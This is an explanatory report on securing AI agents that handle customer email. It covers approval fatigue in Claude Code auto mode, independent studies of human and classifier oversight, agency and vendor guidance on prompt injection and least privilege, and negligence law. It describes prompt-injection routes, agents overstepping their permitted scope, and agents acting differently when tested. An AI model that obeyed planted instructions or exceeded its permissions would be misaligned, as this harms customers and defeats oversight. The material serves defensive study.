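Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026, the company published an experiment on approval fatigue in its post announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful.

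The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

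The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5 percent, so adding their review after the automated check would still have left 110 undetected. People might catch more if they saw only the few prompts that an automated check passed to them, but the study did not test that.

Refusals also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality and not its safety, but they suggest that people engage with a decision when it is infrequent and they have a view on it.

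### How much weight the result can bear

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two percentage points. The doubts concern the design.

The testers had little to lose, since a dangerous command could not delete their work or expose their customers, and they may have wanted to finish and collect their pay. An employee responsible for a real database would probably be more careful. But other features of the study would have made mistakes less likely than in ordinary work. People who know they are being watched usually take more care, and these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a fraudulent refund request may look just like an honest one.

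Each tester saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, which is realistic because attacks are rare. But fatigue alone may not explain the drop from 17 to 5 percent, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic does not say how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode wrongly stopped 0.4 percent of harmless actions in real use and missed 17 percent of dangerous ones.

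Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells Claude Code and tells customers in the same post that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Its second piece of evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

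Even if real employees had caught the commands at four times the testers' rate, they would have caught only 54 percent of them.

### What independent studies found

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had no company funding. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

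Participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the seven questionable actions. That is far more than 13.6 percent, perhaps because they could understand the prompts, had only 18 to review, and saw a questionable action every few clicks. But 12 of the 34 people in this group still let the agent read private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

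A second group saw fewer prompts because a model approved the actions it classified as routine. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who blocked about 54 percent. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore did not make people more careful, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A support manager who sets every tool to "ask" likewise postpones the decision until the prompt appears.

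Surveys suggest that approval fatigue affects developers as well as paid testers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 203 surveyed developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. The action most often approved without close review was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is how data usually escapes.

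Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. A retailer should not expect training on prompt injection alone to fix the problem.

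Better displays have had mixed results. In a 12-person study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned summary of an agent's work helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their visitors. Its 22 participants avoided most types of trick more often when overseeing an agent than when working alone. For pre-ticked boxes, for example, the avoidance rate rose from 33 to 80 percent. The improvement was partly due to the agent, OpenAI's Operator, which paused to ask about sensitive steps. But overseeing the agent also narrowed participants' attention to the path it took.

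An independent study also found gaps in automated review. Ji and colleagues gave an earlier version of auto mode deliberately vague requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The system missed 94.4 percent of the excessive actions with the narrowest potential damage and 77.6 percent of those with the widest. One reason was that it let agents edit files inside a project without any check, and such edits made up 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something. The study tested agents overstepping their permission, not attacks, and its cases were designed to be harder than ordinary work. Still, the results show how much the 89 percent figure depends on the danger being obvious.

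### Replace the button, or keep it for rare decisions?

On one reading of this evidence, frequent prompts give so little protection that an automated check is the more careful choice. It is not subject to fatigue, and it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical where decisions come too fast, and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. On this view, a retailer whose only safeguard is a confirmation button would protect its customers better by adding an automated check than by hiring a second person to confirm actions.

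Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous actions. At that rate, an agent that obeyed every planted instruction would give an attacker an even chance of success after six independent attempts. Willison recommends looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. By that reasoning, the retailer should first put fixed limits on what the agent can do, then reserve human approval for the few irreversible actions that remain. Replacing the approval button with a classifier would not fix the main problem, which is that the agent has too much access.

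The second reading is stronger for an agent that handles strangers' emails, because a fixed limit still holds when both the person and the classifier are wrong. The two readings are compatible, since an automated check can screen the routine actions that the limits allow and a person can decide the rest. Neither reading supports relying on an approval button alone if staff press it hundreds of times a day. A button might be enough for an agent that requests approval for a large payment twice a week and shows the account it would pay.

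### Making approval work at the retailer

The limits come first because they determine how many actions are left to approve. Suppose the retailer sends replies only to the address on file, pays refunds only to the original payment method, and grants small refunds automatically when the courier's records support them. If staff must then decide on a refund for 2 percent of the 10,000 daily emails, they have 200 cases a day. At two minutes each, these take under seven hours, compared with 83 hours to glance at every draft.

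*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight requires, and lists ways for deployers to counter this. Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval, so the retailer should not pay its refund reviewers by the number of cases they clear.

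Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. With two false claims a day, the retailer would have about 40 results after a month, enough to tell whether its staff catch most of them or almost none. Those who miss several may need a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could misuse it to judge performance. But without some test of this kind, a record of approvals doesn't show whether staff reviewed the cases carefully.

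## What do security agencies, standards bodies and vendors tell deployers to do?

The most detailed official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in four other countries. The agencies published it on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies say it is not legal advice, but a court might still consider it.

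### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They treat prompt injection mainly as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and don't give it a separate category.

Their example of a privilege risk is a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

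The design example closely resembles the retailer's case. An agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account details, and the company adds another firm's scheduling component without checking what it can access. The agent checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the saved results. An attacker who compromises the component can therefore use account functions that should require a new check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even a perfect defence of the retailer's inbox would not stop this attack, because it doesn't require an email.

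Behaviour risks include an employee getting an agent to delete firewall logs, and agents acting differently when tested. Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another, so that one agent can treat another's invented answer as fact. In the accountability example, several agents together approve a wrong payment, but each keeps only part of the record, so nobody can work out which one caused the error. A retailer with records split up like this would struggle to tell a customer how their data got out.

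### What the agencies ask of deployers

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, about 60 of them for vendors and organisations that deploy and operate agents. The agencies call least privilege critical but otherwise hardly rank the practices. Some, such as making an agent prove cryptographically that its code is unmodified, are too difficult for most retailers to implement unless the vendor provides them.

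Least privilege limits how long an agent has access as well as what it can access. The agencies recommend giving an agent credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them, and checking its permissions again on every request. The retailer's lookup tool would check permission for each record the agent requested, instead of giving the agent access to the database for the day.

The agencies also recommend separating roles, for example between an agent that reads and one that acts, with strict controls on what passes between them. Those controls matter more than the separation, as Alhindi's team of five agents showed, but the agencies do not define a safe handoff. They also recommend isolating high-risk agents in separate parts of the network and denying them write access to the logs.

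The agencies say agents should use only tools on an approved list, and that the list should specify versions because an update can change what a tool does. They address this advice, and their advice on separate roles, mainly to developers and vendors. A retailer that buys a finished product would have to ask its vendor about both.

The agencies advise deployers to log prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions and the model's internal reasoning. They acknowledge that these logs grow very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything useful in them.

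In a staged rollout, the deployer widens the agent's access as evidence accumulates and narrows it after failures. The retailer might let the agent draft replies for a month, then answer delivery questions by itself, and only later grant small refunds. The agencies also want deployers to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, so the retailer should have a named person who can refuse the next expansion of access.

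The agencies want people to review actions where an error could do serious harm, and they list "network egress", meaning data leaving the network, as an example. Every reply from a support agent leaves the network, so applying this advice literally would require 10,000 approvals a day at the retailer, under conditions in which people approve almost everything. But the agencies also tell deployers to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The retailer could reasonably use that classification to exempt plain-text replies to the address on file and keep approval for large refunds.

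The agencies also suggest using models to check models, through filters for planted instructions, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and agreement among several agents before a moderately important action. These checks may help as extra layers, but one well-written email could fool several agents built on the same model.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies give their most restrictive advice in the introduction, where they say that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." A support agent that handles home addresses and payment status hardly fits that description, and neither do many of the products discussed so far, such as an assistant that searches an employee's whole mailbox. The agencies themselves begin by observing that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure.

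The agencies most likely meant that sensitive work should wait until security practices and standards mature, not that it should be banned permanently. In their conclusion, they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually, and their recommendations for high-stakes actions would be unnecessary if AI agents never took any. But they don't explain how a deployer would know when practices and standards are mature enough.

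They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary. If most of the retailer's customers write to ask where their parcel is, a better tracking page might reduce risk more than any control on the agent.

### The UK's advice on prompt injection

In a December 2025 post, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, gives a more precise test for an agent that reads strangers' messages. He recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The principle came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so it should not give that access to a model that is reading the outsider's email.

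The retailer can apply this test by imagining that it hands each tool directly to an attacker. A tool that searches the whole customer database fails. The restricted support agent described earlier nearly passes, because its tools would be of little use to an attacker.

David C prefers fixed safeguards outside the model to trying to keep hostile text away from it. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and against products whose sellers promise to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, which can reveal an attacker refining an attack, but not one who has practised elsewhere.

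The NCSC added interim advice in August 2026, with formal guidance to follow. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls among the NCSC's recommendations. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, by the consultant Carl Heaton (2026), explains that deployers should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, from only making suggestions, to acting with a person approving each step, to acting alone. The NCSC also tells deployers not to rely on the model's built-in safety features.

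### NIST's unfinished work

US companies often turn to NIST for detailed security controls. NIST has several projects on agents, but by early December 2026 it had not published the one deployers most need.

In January 2026 NIST asked the public about threats to agents and ways to reduce them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, share information and promote standards.

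The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, analysed the responses in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Among the most common requests were a set of controls specifically for agents, an enforcement layer that applies fixed rules, and least privilege. Anthropic and Microsoft both objected that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, as when a support agent leaks data using its own valid credentials. A response from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. For the retailer's 10,000 emails a day, that would mean between ten failures a day and one every ten days.

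NIST also launched a standards programme for agents in February. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards and open protocols, funds research into how agents identify themselves, and will produce voluntary guidelines.

The set of controls that respondents requested would come from a NIST project to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, each a selection of controls from the catalogue adjusted for a particular kind of system. One is for single agents and another is for groups of agents. In early December, the project page listed no published draft of either, and its most advanced document was a January outline for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence"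 instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new title does not mean that the overlays concern more powerful systems.

Two other publications are less useful to a deployer. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. A month earlier, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommended least privilege and, where possible, a strict allowlist for network access. That document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, on the grounds that the attacker instructed the agent.

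### OWASP and Singapore

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first entry is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, often through planted instructions. The others are tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

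The six agencies and OpenAI refer deployers to OWASP's list. It is a good starting point for a review because it covers dangers that a company focused on hostile emails might miss. But the list ranks risks, so a retailer can show that it considered all ten without doing much about any of them.

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, released a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data; making people meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints for human approval; applying technical controls, such as testing and access only to approved services; and helping users act responsibly through information and training. The last part gets less attention in the other guidance, though Wu and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt that training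 alone achieves much.

### OpenAI's guide for companies

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published in August, is a vendor's advice to its customers' security teams. It offers three ways to describe what an agent could do:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, every action it can take and every destination it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the deployer has enforced its controls.
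- The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

If the retailer's agent can open any customer record and write to anyone, a successful attack could expose the whole database. If the agent can open only one record per session and reply only to the address on file, the exposure would be limited to roughly one customer's own data. For refunds, the maximum loss depends on how often the agent can act. With a limit of £40 per refund, 500 fraudulent emails could still cost the retailer £20,000 unless it also caps the daily total.

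OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted content to a serious effect, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect even if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. The boundary should be close to what it protects; for example, the payment system should enforce a limit on refunds. A model that reviews actions can flag them for escalation, but OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to prevent an action that must never happen automatically.

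One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. OpenAI notes that requiring approval before sending limits one way data can get out, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and other routes remain open. EchoLeak used one of those other routes.

OpenAI also recommends testing tools in combination, because "sensitive-data access paired with external send creates a disclosure path". Under that advice, the support manager who adds a web-search tool in the third month would have to test it together with the existing mailbox and database connectors. If an incident occurs, the retailer must both stop the agent and cancel its credentials, because stopping the agent may leave a valid access key with another service, and cancelling the key may not stop work already under way.

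OpenAI, which sells agents, states that whoever deploys one remains responsible for the outcome. This position benefits OpenAI as a vendor, though it accepts responsibility for securing the service when it runs the platform itself. Its technical advice is largely the same as the government agencies', and some of it would discourage customers from giving its products broad access.

### The controls compared

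All of these recommendations are voluntary. The third column therefore shows how strongly each source words its advice.

| Control | Who asks for it | How firmly | How a deployer could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; NIST, NSA and CISA; OpenAI; Singapore | Very firmly; the six agencies say never to grant broad or unrestricted access | A dated export of permissions, matched to the task |
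| Limits enforced outside the model | David C; OpenAI; Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Firmly; David C puts them ahead of filtering content | Tests that assume the model obeys the attacker |
| Restricted outbound destinations | NIST, NSA and CISA; OpenAI; Singapore | A strict allowlist "where possible" from the three US agencies | Firewall rules and records of blocked requests |
| Human approval | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; OpenAI; Singapore | Firmly for high-impact actions; OpenAI also accepts a policy check in many cases | Approval records, plus the share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
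| Separate roles and isolation | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommended, partly to developers | A map of what passes between agents, and tests of each handoff |
| Approved tools | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; OpenAI | Recommended, with a review of changes | A list of tools and versions, with an owner for each |
| Logging | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; David C; OpenAI | Firmly, but they differ on how much to keep | The full history of a case that an auditor picks |
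| Staged rollout | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; OpenAI | Firmly | Dated decisions, each with the test results behind it |
| Named accountability | Australian Signals Directorate and partners; OpenAI; Singapore | Firmly | A policy that names the owner of each agent |
| Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | "Should only", though their conclusion is softer | Difficult, because they set no threshold |
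| No agent with all three capabilities | Nobody outright; David C comes closest | No general rule | A list of each session's data, inputs and outbound channels |

The sources agree most on limiting what an agent can access and enforcing those limits outside the model. This advice is consistent with the test results for filters and human approval.

Their main practical disagreement concerns logs. The six agencies want deployers to record nearly everything, while OpenAI recommends keeping references and decisions but minimising private content. A complete log of the support agent's work would be a second copy of the retailer's customer data, and might be easier for a thief to read than the original. OpenAI's approach seems better for routine cases, provided the retailer can still reconstruct what the agent read and where it sent the result.

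### No outright ban on the combination

Neither the six agencies nor OpenAI forbids deployers from combining private data, untrusted input and external communication in one agent. David C would forbid privileged tools for a model that reads outsiders' emails, but whether looking up one customer's order is "privileged" depends on who requests it. Meta's Rule of Two is stricter than most official guidance, but it allows all three properties under supervision.

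A ban on combining all three capabilities would be easy to check, but it would rule out most useful email assistants and support agents, even those with tight limits on each capability. It would also permit some dangerous agents, such as one that can delete records but not send messages. General guidance for every kind of agent can reasonably omit such a ban.

Deployers can follow the same advice in very different ways. To apply least privilege, one retailer might give its agent access to a single customer record per session. Another might give its agent read-only access to every record, reasoning that any customer could write in. Both could claim to have granted only the access the task needs, yet one planted email could expose a single customer at the first company and all of them at the second. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of the data each agent can reach and the actions it can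 take, which would at least make that difference visible before an attacker found it.

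## How would a court decide whether a deployer was careless?

Suppose a planted email succeeds against the retailer whose agent can read every record, and a customer sues. The retailer argues that it granted only the access the task needed and that the official guidance was voluntary. To prove breach of duty, the customer must show that the retailer more likely than not took less than reasonable care. A jury usually decides that question in the United States, while in England a judge almost always decides it alone.

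The customer's lawyers will normally point to specific precautions that the retailer did not take, such as limits on where the agent can send data. The court then decides whether a careful company in the retailer's position would have taken them.

### The reasonable person

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, trace the modern test of reasonable care to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. A man's neighbours repeatedly warned him that his hayrick was a fire risk. He did not believe them, and the hay caught fire and damaged nearby buildings. The court held him liable because it judged his conduct against that of a person of ordinary prudence, regardless of his own opinion of the danger. Under the same test, managers' sincere belief that their agent was safe would not be a defence.

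The standard is the same for beginners and experts. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that a newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as a professional racing driver. He argues that, under the same standard, everyone who builds a model would have to know the commonly used techniques but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research. He writes mainly about developers, but adds that users of pretrained systems would be at fault for using them carelessly.

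On that approach, a court would probably expect the retailer to know about allowlists and restricted database access, which security staff used long before AI agents existed. It would be much less likely to expect CaMeL, which began as a research system, or a feature that Microsoft still calls experimental. That could change within a year or two if such systems become ordinary products.

### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

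Lawyers call an industry's usual practice its custom. If most companies let their support agents search the whole customer database, that custom helps the retailer, because it suggests that people who know the business consider the risk acceptable. But it does not decide the case. The leading American decision concerns two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, which were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank.

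Four other tugs had taken shelter at the Delaware breakwater the day before, and three of their captains testified that they had heard weather reports by radio. The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but these belonged to the captains and barely worked. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial judge, Coxe, found no other fault with how the tugs handled the voyage, since the sky and the barometer had given no clear warning until it was too late to turn back. The claim against the tugs therefore depended on whether their owner had a duty to supply working radios. No statute required radios, but one captain testified that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried one, and Coxe held that such a widespread practice created the duty.

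Judge Learned Hand upheld the result in 1932 for a different reason. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces a shortened version of his opinion. Hand denied that any such custom existed, because only one company supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews. He still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts have the final say. He called the other owners "too slack" because a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and already in use on some tugs.

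Hand found the tugs unseaworthy, a concept from maritime law, but American courts have since applied his reasoning to negligence in general. Outbound controls on agents fit that reasoning quite well because they are fairly cheap, ordinary firewalls can enforce many of them, and some vendors already offer them. The captains' own radios also resemble the agent that a support manager assembles from connectors, since in both cases the company benefits from equipment it neither supplied nor checked.

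The decision does not make every precaution compulsory once a competitor adopts it. Both captains admitted that they would probably have sheltered if they had heard the forecast, so a working radio would almost certainly have saved the barges without interfering with towing. A labelling system that stops an agent from finishing a third of its tasks is much harder to call imperative.

Hurwitz and Lu add that courts value custom because it reflects what an industry has learned over many years. Companies have had little time to learn how to configure AI agents safely, so their customs in 2026 are weaker evidence of good practice than older customs, such as how engineers inspect bridges.

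### What voluntary guidance can prove

The guidance from security agencies and vendors is even newer and has the same weakness. Hurwitz and Lu examined 107 reported cases involving industry standards and found that complying with a standard almost never settled liability, while failing to comply was rarely enough by itself to prove carelessness. They used ChatGPT to draft the survey from their case summaries and then revised it, and they acknowledge that their sample is not comprehensive. The survey is therefore a better guide to the arguments courts hear than to how often each succeeds.

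A customer could use the six agencies' May 2026 guidance to show that the retailer should have known about the danger and that a remedy was practical. The jury could also treat its recommendations as a benchmark for reasonable care. The retailer might answer that some of them were meant for others. In the cases Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, courts often asked whether a standard applied to the defendant, for example when someone cited a safety rule for employers against a manufacturer. The agencies' advice on approved tools is mainly for developers and vendors, so it would carry less weight against the retailer than their advice on permissions.

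The date of the leak also matters. If it happened in March 2026, the retailer could not have read guidance published in May. Courts generally distinguish what people knew and expected at the time from what was technically possible. A customer may sometimes use a later standard to show that a precaution was already possible, but not that every careful company had adopted it.

An expert witness would usually have to connect the guidance to the retailer's system. American judges can exclude experts who cite a standard without applying it to the facts, such as one who only tells the jury that OWASP lists ten risks. Tracing how a planted email reached an unrestricted search tool would give the expert a stronger basis for an opinion.

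The retailer's own documents may be more damaging than any official guidance. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that customers' lawyers can use a company's internal policies and public promises as evidence of the care it owed. Och advises companies to write realistic policies and follow them. If the retailer's policy promised that staff would carefully review every reply, but its records showed one employee approving 500 an hour, the policy would strengthen the case against it. A policy does not automatically create a legal duty, however. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts often also require proof that someone relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk.

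### When a statute or a profession sets the standard

Sometimes a legislature has already decided what reasonable care requires. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute can establish breach of duty without further argument about what a reasonable person would have done, provided the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the New York courts applied this doctrine to someone who had travelled at night without legally required lights.

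The broken rule must also be relevant to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The appeal court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove that the treatment was careless. Similarly, a retailer's failure to file a form about its use of AI would not prove that it had configured its agent badly.

Negligence per se works best when a statute requires something specific. A statute that required every customer-service agent to use an approved list of destinations could work like the lighting law. One that required only "reasonable security" would still leave the court to decide what was reasonable. According to Och, no single federal standard defines reasonable care for AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions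 for using them, but does not require deployers to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent.

Even a specific statute would set only a minimum, so a retailer that complied could still be careless if a reasonable company would have done more, unless the legislature had expressly protected compliant companies. English law treats breaches of statute differently. A claimant can sue directly for breach of statutory duty only if Parliament intended to allow such claims. Otherwise, the breach is at most evidence of negligence.

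In medicine and law, courts replace the ordinary test with a professional standard and ask whether the defendant followed a practice that the profession accepts. Custom therefore matters far more than it does under the ordinary test. Choi explains that where a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows a minority school meets the standard even if the majority strongly disapproves. He thinks the professional standard arguably suits AI developers better than the ordinary test because their methods are still changing and experts disagree about them.

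American courts may hesitate to apply the professional standard to computer scientists. Hurwitz and Lu observe that it usually applies to self-regulating professions, whose members need a licence and can lose it, and that computer science is not one of them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) nevertheless expects courts to hold AI developers to a different standard from everyday users because of the developers' expertise. It adds that an accepted practice would have to withstand "logical scrutiny".

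English law applies its professional test to anyone who claims a special skill, whether or not they need a licence. Under *Bolam* (1957), such a person is not negligent if a responsible body of experts would accept what they did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the experts' view must have a logical basis. An English consultant who configured the retailer's agent would probably be judged by this test.

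The retailer claims no special skill in AI, so the ordinary test should apply to it in both countries. Choi's argument is also weaker for deployers than for developers. Experts disagree about how to train a safe model, but they largely agree that there should be limits on where an agent that reads strangers' emails can send data. A law firm whose agent leaked clients' files could face the professional standard, because its lawyers owe their clients professional care whether or not they use AI.

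### The Hand formula

If neither a statute nor a profession settles the matter, the court must weigh the precaution against the danger. Hand (1947) expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, fifteen years after the tug case. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a group of barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Other boats with pumps were close enough to save the Anna C, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the previous evening.

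The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables, which were the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without figures. He reasoned that an accident was reasonably likely because the harbour was crowded, wartime crews were moving barges in a hurry and the January days were short. Keeping the attendant aboard during daylight working hours was a modest burden, and Hand held that it was fair to require this. He left open whether the requirement would also apply at night, when local custom might decide. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking but recovered in full for the collision damage, which the attendant could not have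 prevented.

Hand included more than money in the burden. He wrote that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes and that the barge must not become a "prison". For an AI agent, the burden includes the questions it can no longer answer, extra work for staff and delays for customers. *Operational Agency* (2026), which applies the formula to AI, also counts the effort of building filters, human oversight and other safeguards as part of the burden.

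### The support agent in figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a leak of the retailer's whole customer database would cost its customers $8 million, and the chance of such a leak without outbound limits is 2 percent a year. The expected loss is then $160,000 a year. Outbound limits would cost $60,000 a year, including lost convenience, and cut the chance to 0.2 percent. This would lower the expected loss to $16,000 a year, a reduction of $144,000.

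| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits | $60,000 | 2% → 0.2% | $144,000 | Yes |
| A further step that removes the remaining risk | $500,000 | 0.2% → 0% | $16,000 | No |
| Staff approval of every reply, without outbound limits | $600,000 | 2% → 1.7% | $22,000 | No |

The last row assumes that staff spend 30 seconds on each of 10,000 replies a day, at $20 an hour, and stop 13.6 percent of attacks, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Even reviewers who stopped every attack would save at most $160,000 a year, far less than their wages.

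The court has to assess each precaution separately, by the risk that it removes. If it assessed the first two rows together, the retailer could argue that $560,000 was too much to pay to avoid a loss of $160,000. That is true of the two precautions combined, but it does not excuse leaving out the one that costs $60,000. Likewise, the customer's lawyers can't call the $500,000 precaution reasonable just because the two together would prevent every leak.

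Restricting the agent to one customer's record works differently, because it reduces the loss but not the chance of an attack. If the $8 million consists of $200 for each of 40,000 customers, a successful email would cost only $200, and at a 2 percent chance the expected loss would be $4 a year. A company that had already taken this precaution would have little reason to spend another $60,000 on outbound limits, unless an attacker could easily repeat the attack for thousands of customers. So two retailers could both leave out outbound limits, and only the one that gave its agent the whole database would be careless.

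L has to include the harm to customers as well as the company's own costs. A retailer that counted only its legal bills and lost sales would underestimate what it should spend. The single figure of $8 million also leaves out smaller leaks, and counting them would make the outbound limits more worthwhile.

### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody can confidently give a figure, such as 2 percent, for a particular retailer's chance of a leak each year. Few thefts are on public record, and attackers can choose when and whom to attack, so past frequencies may be a poor guide.

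The formula is still useful because the court can work backwards from the cost. Dividing $60,000 by $8 million gives 0.0075, so the outbound limits are worth buying if they cut the yearly chance of a leak by more than 0.75 percentage points. Across 1,000 similar retailers, that would mean about eight fewer leaks a year. A jury may find it easier to judge whether the reduction exceeds 0.75 points than to estimate the probability itself.

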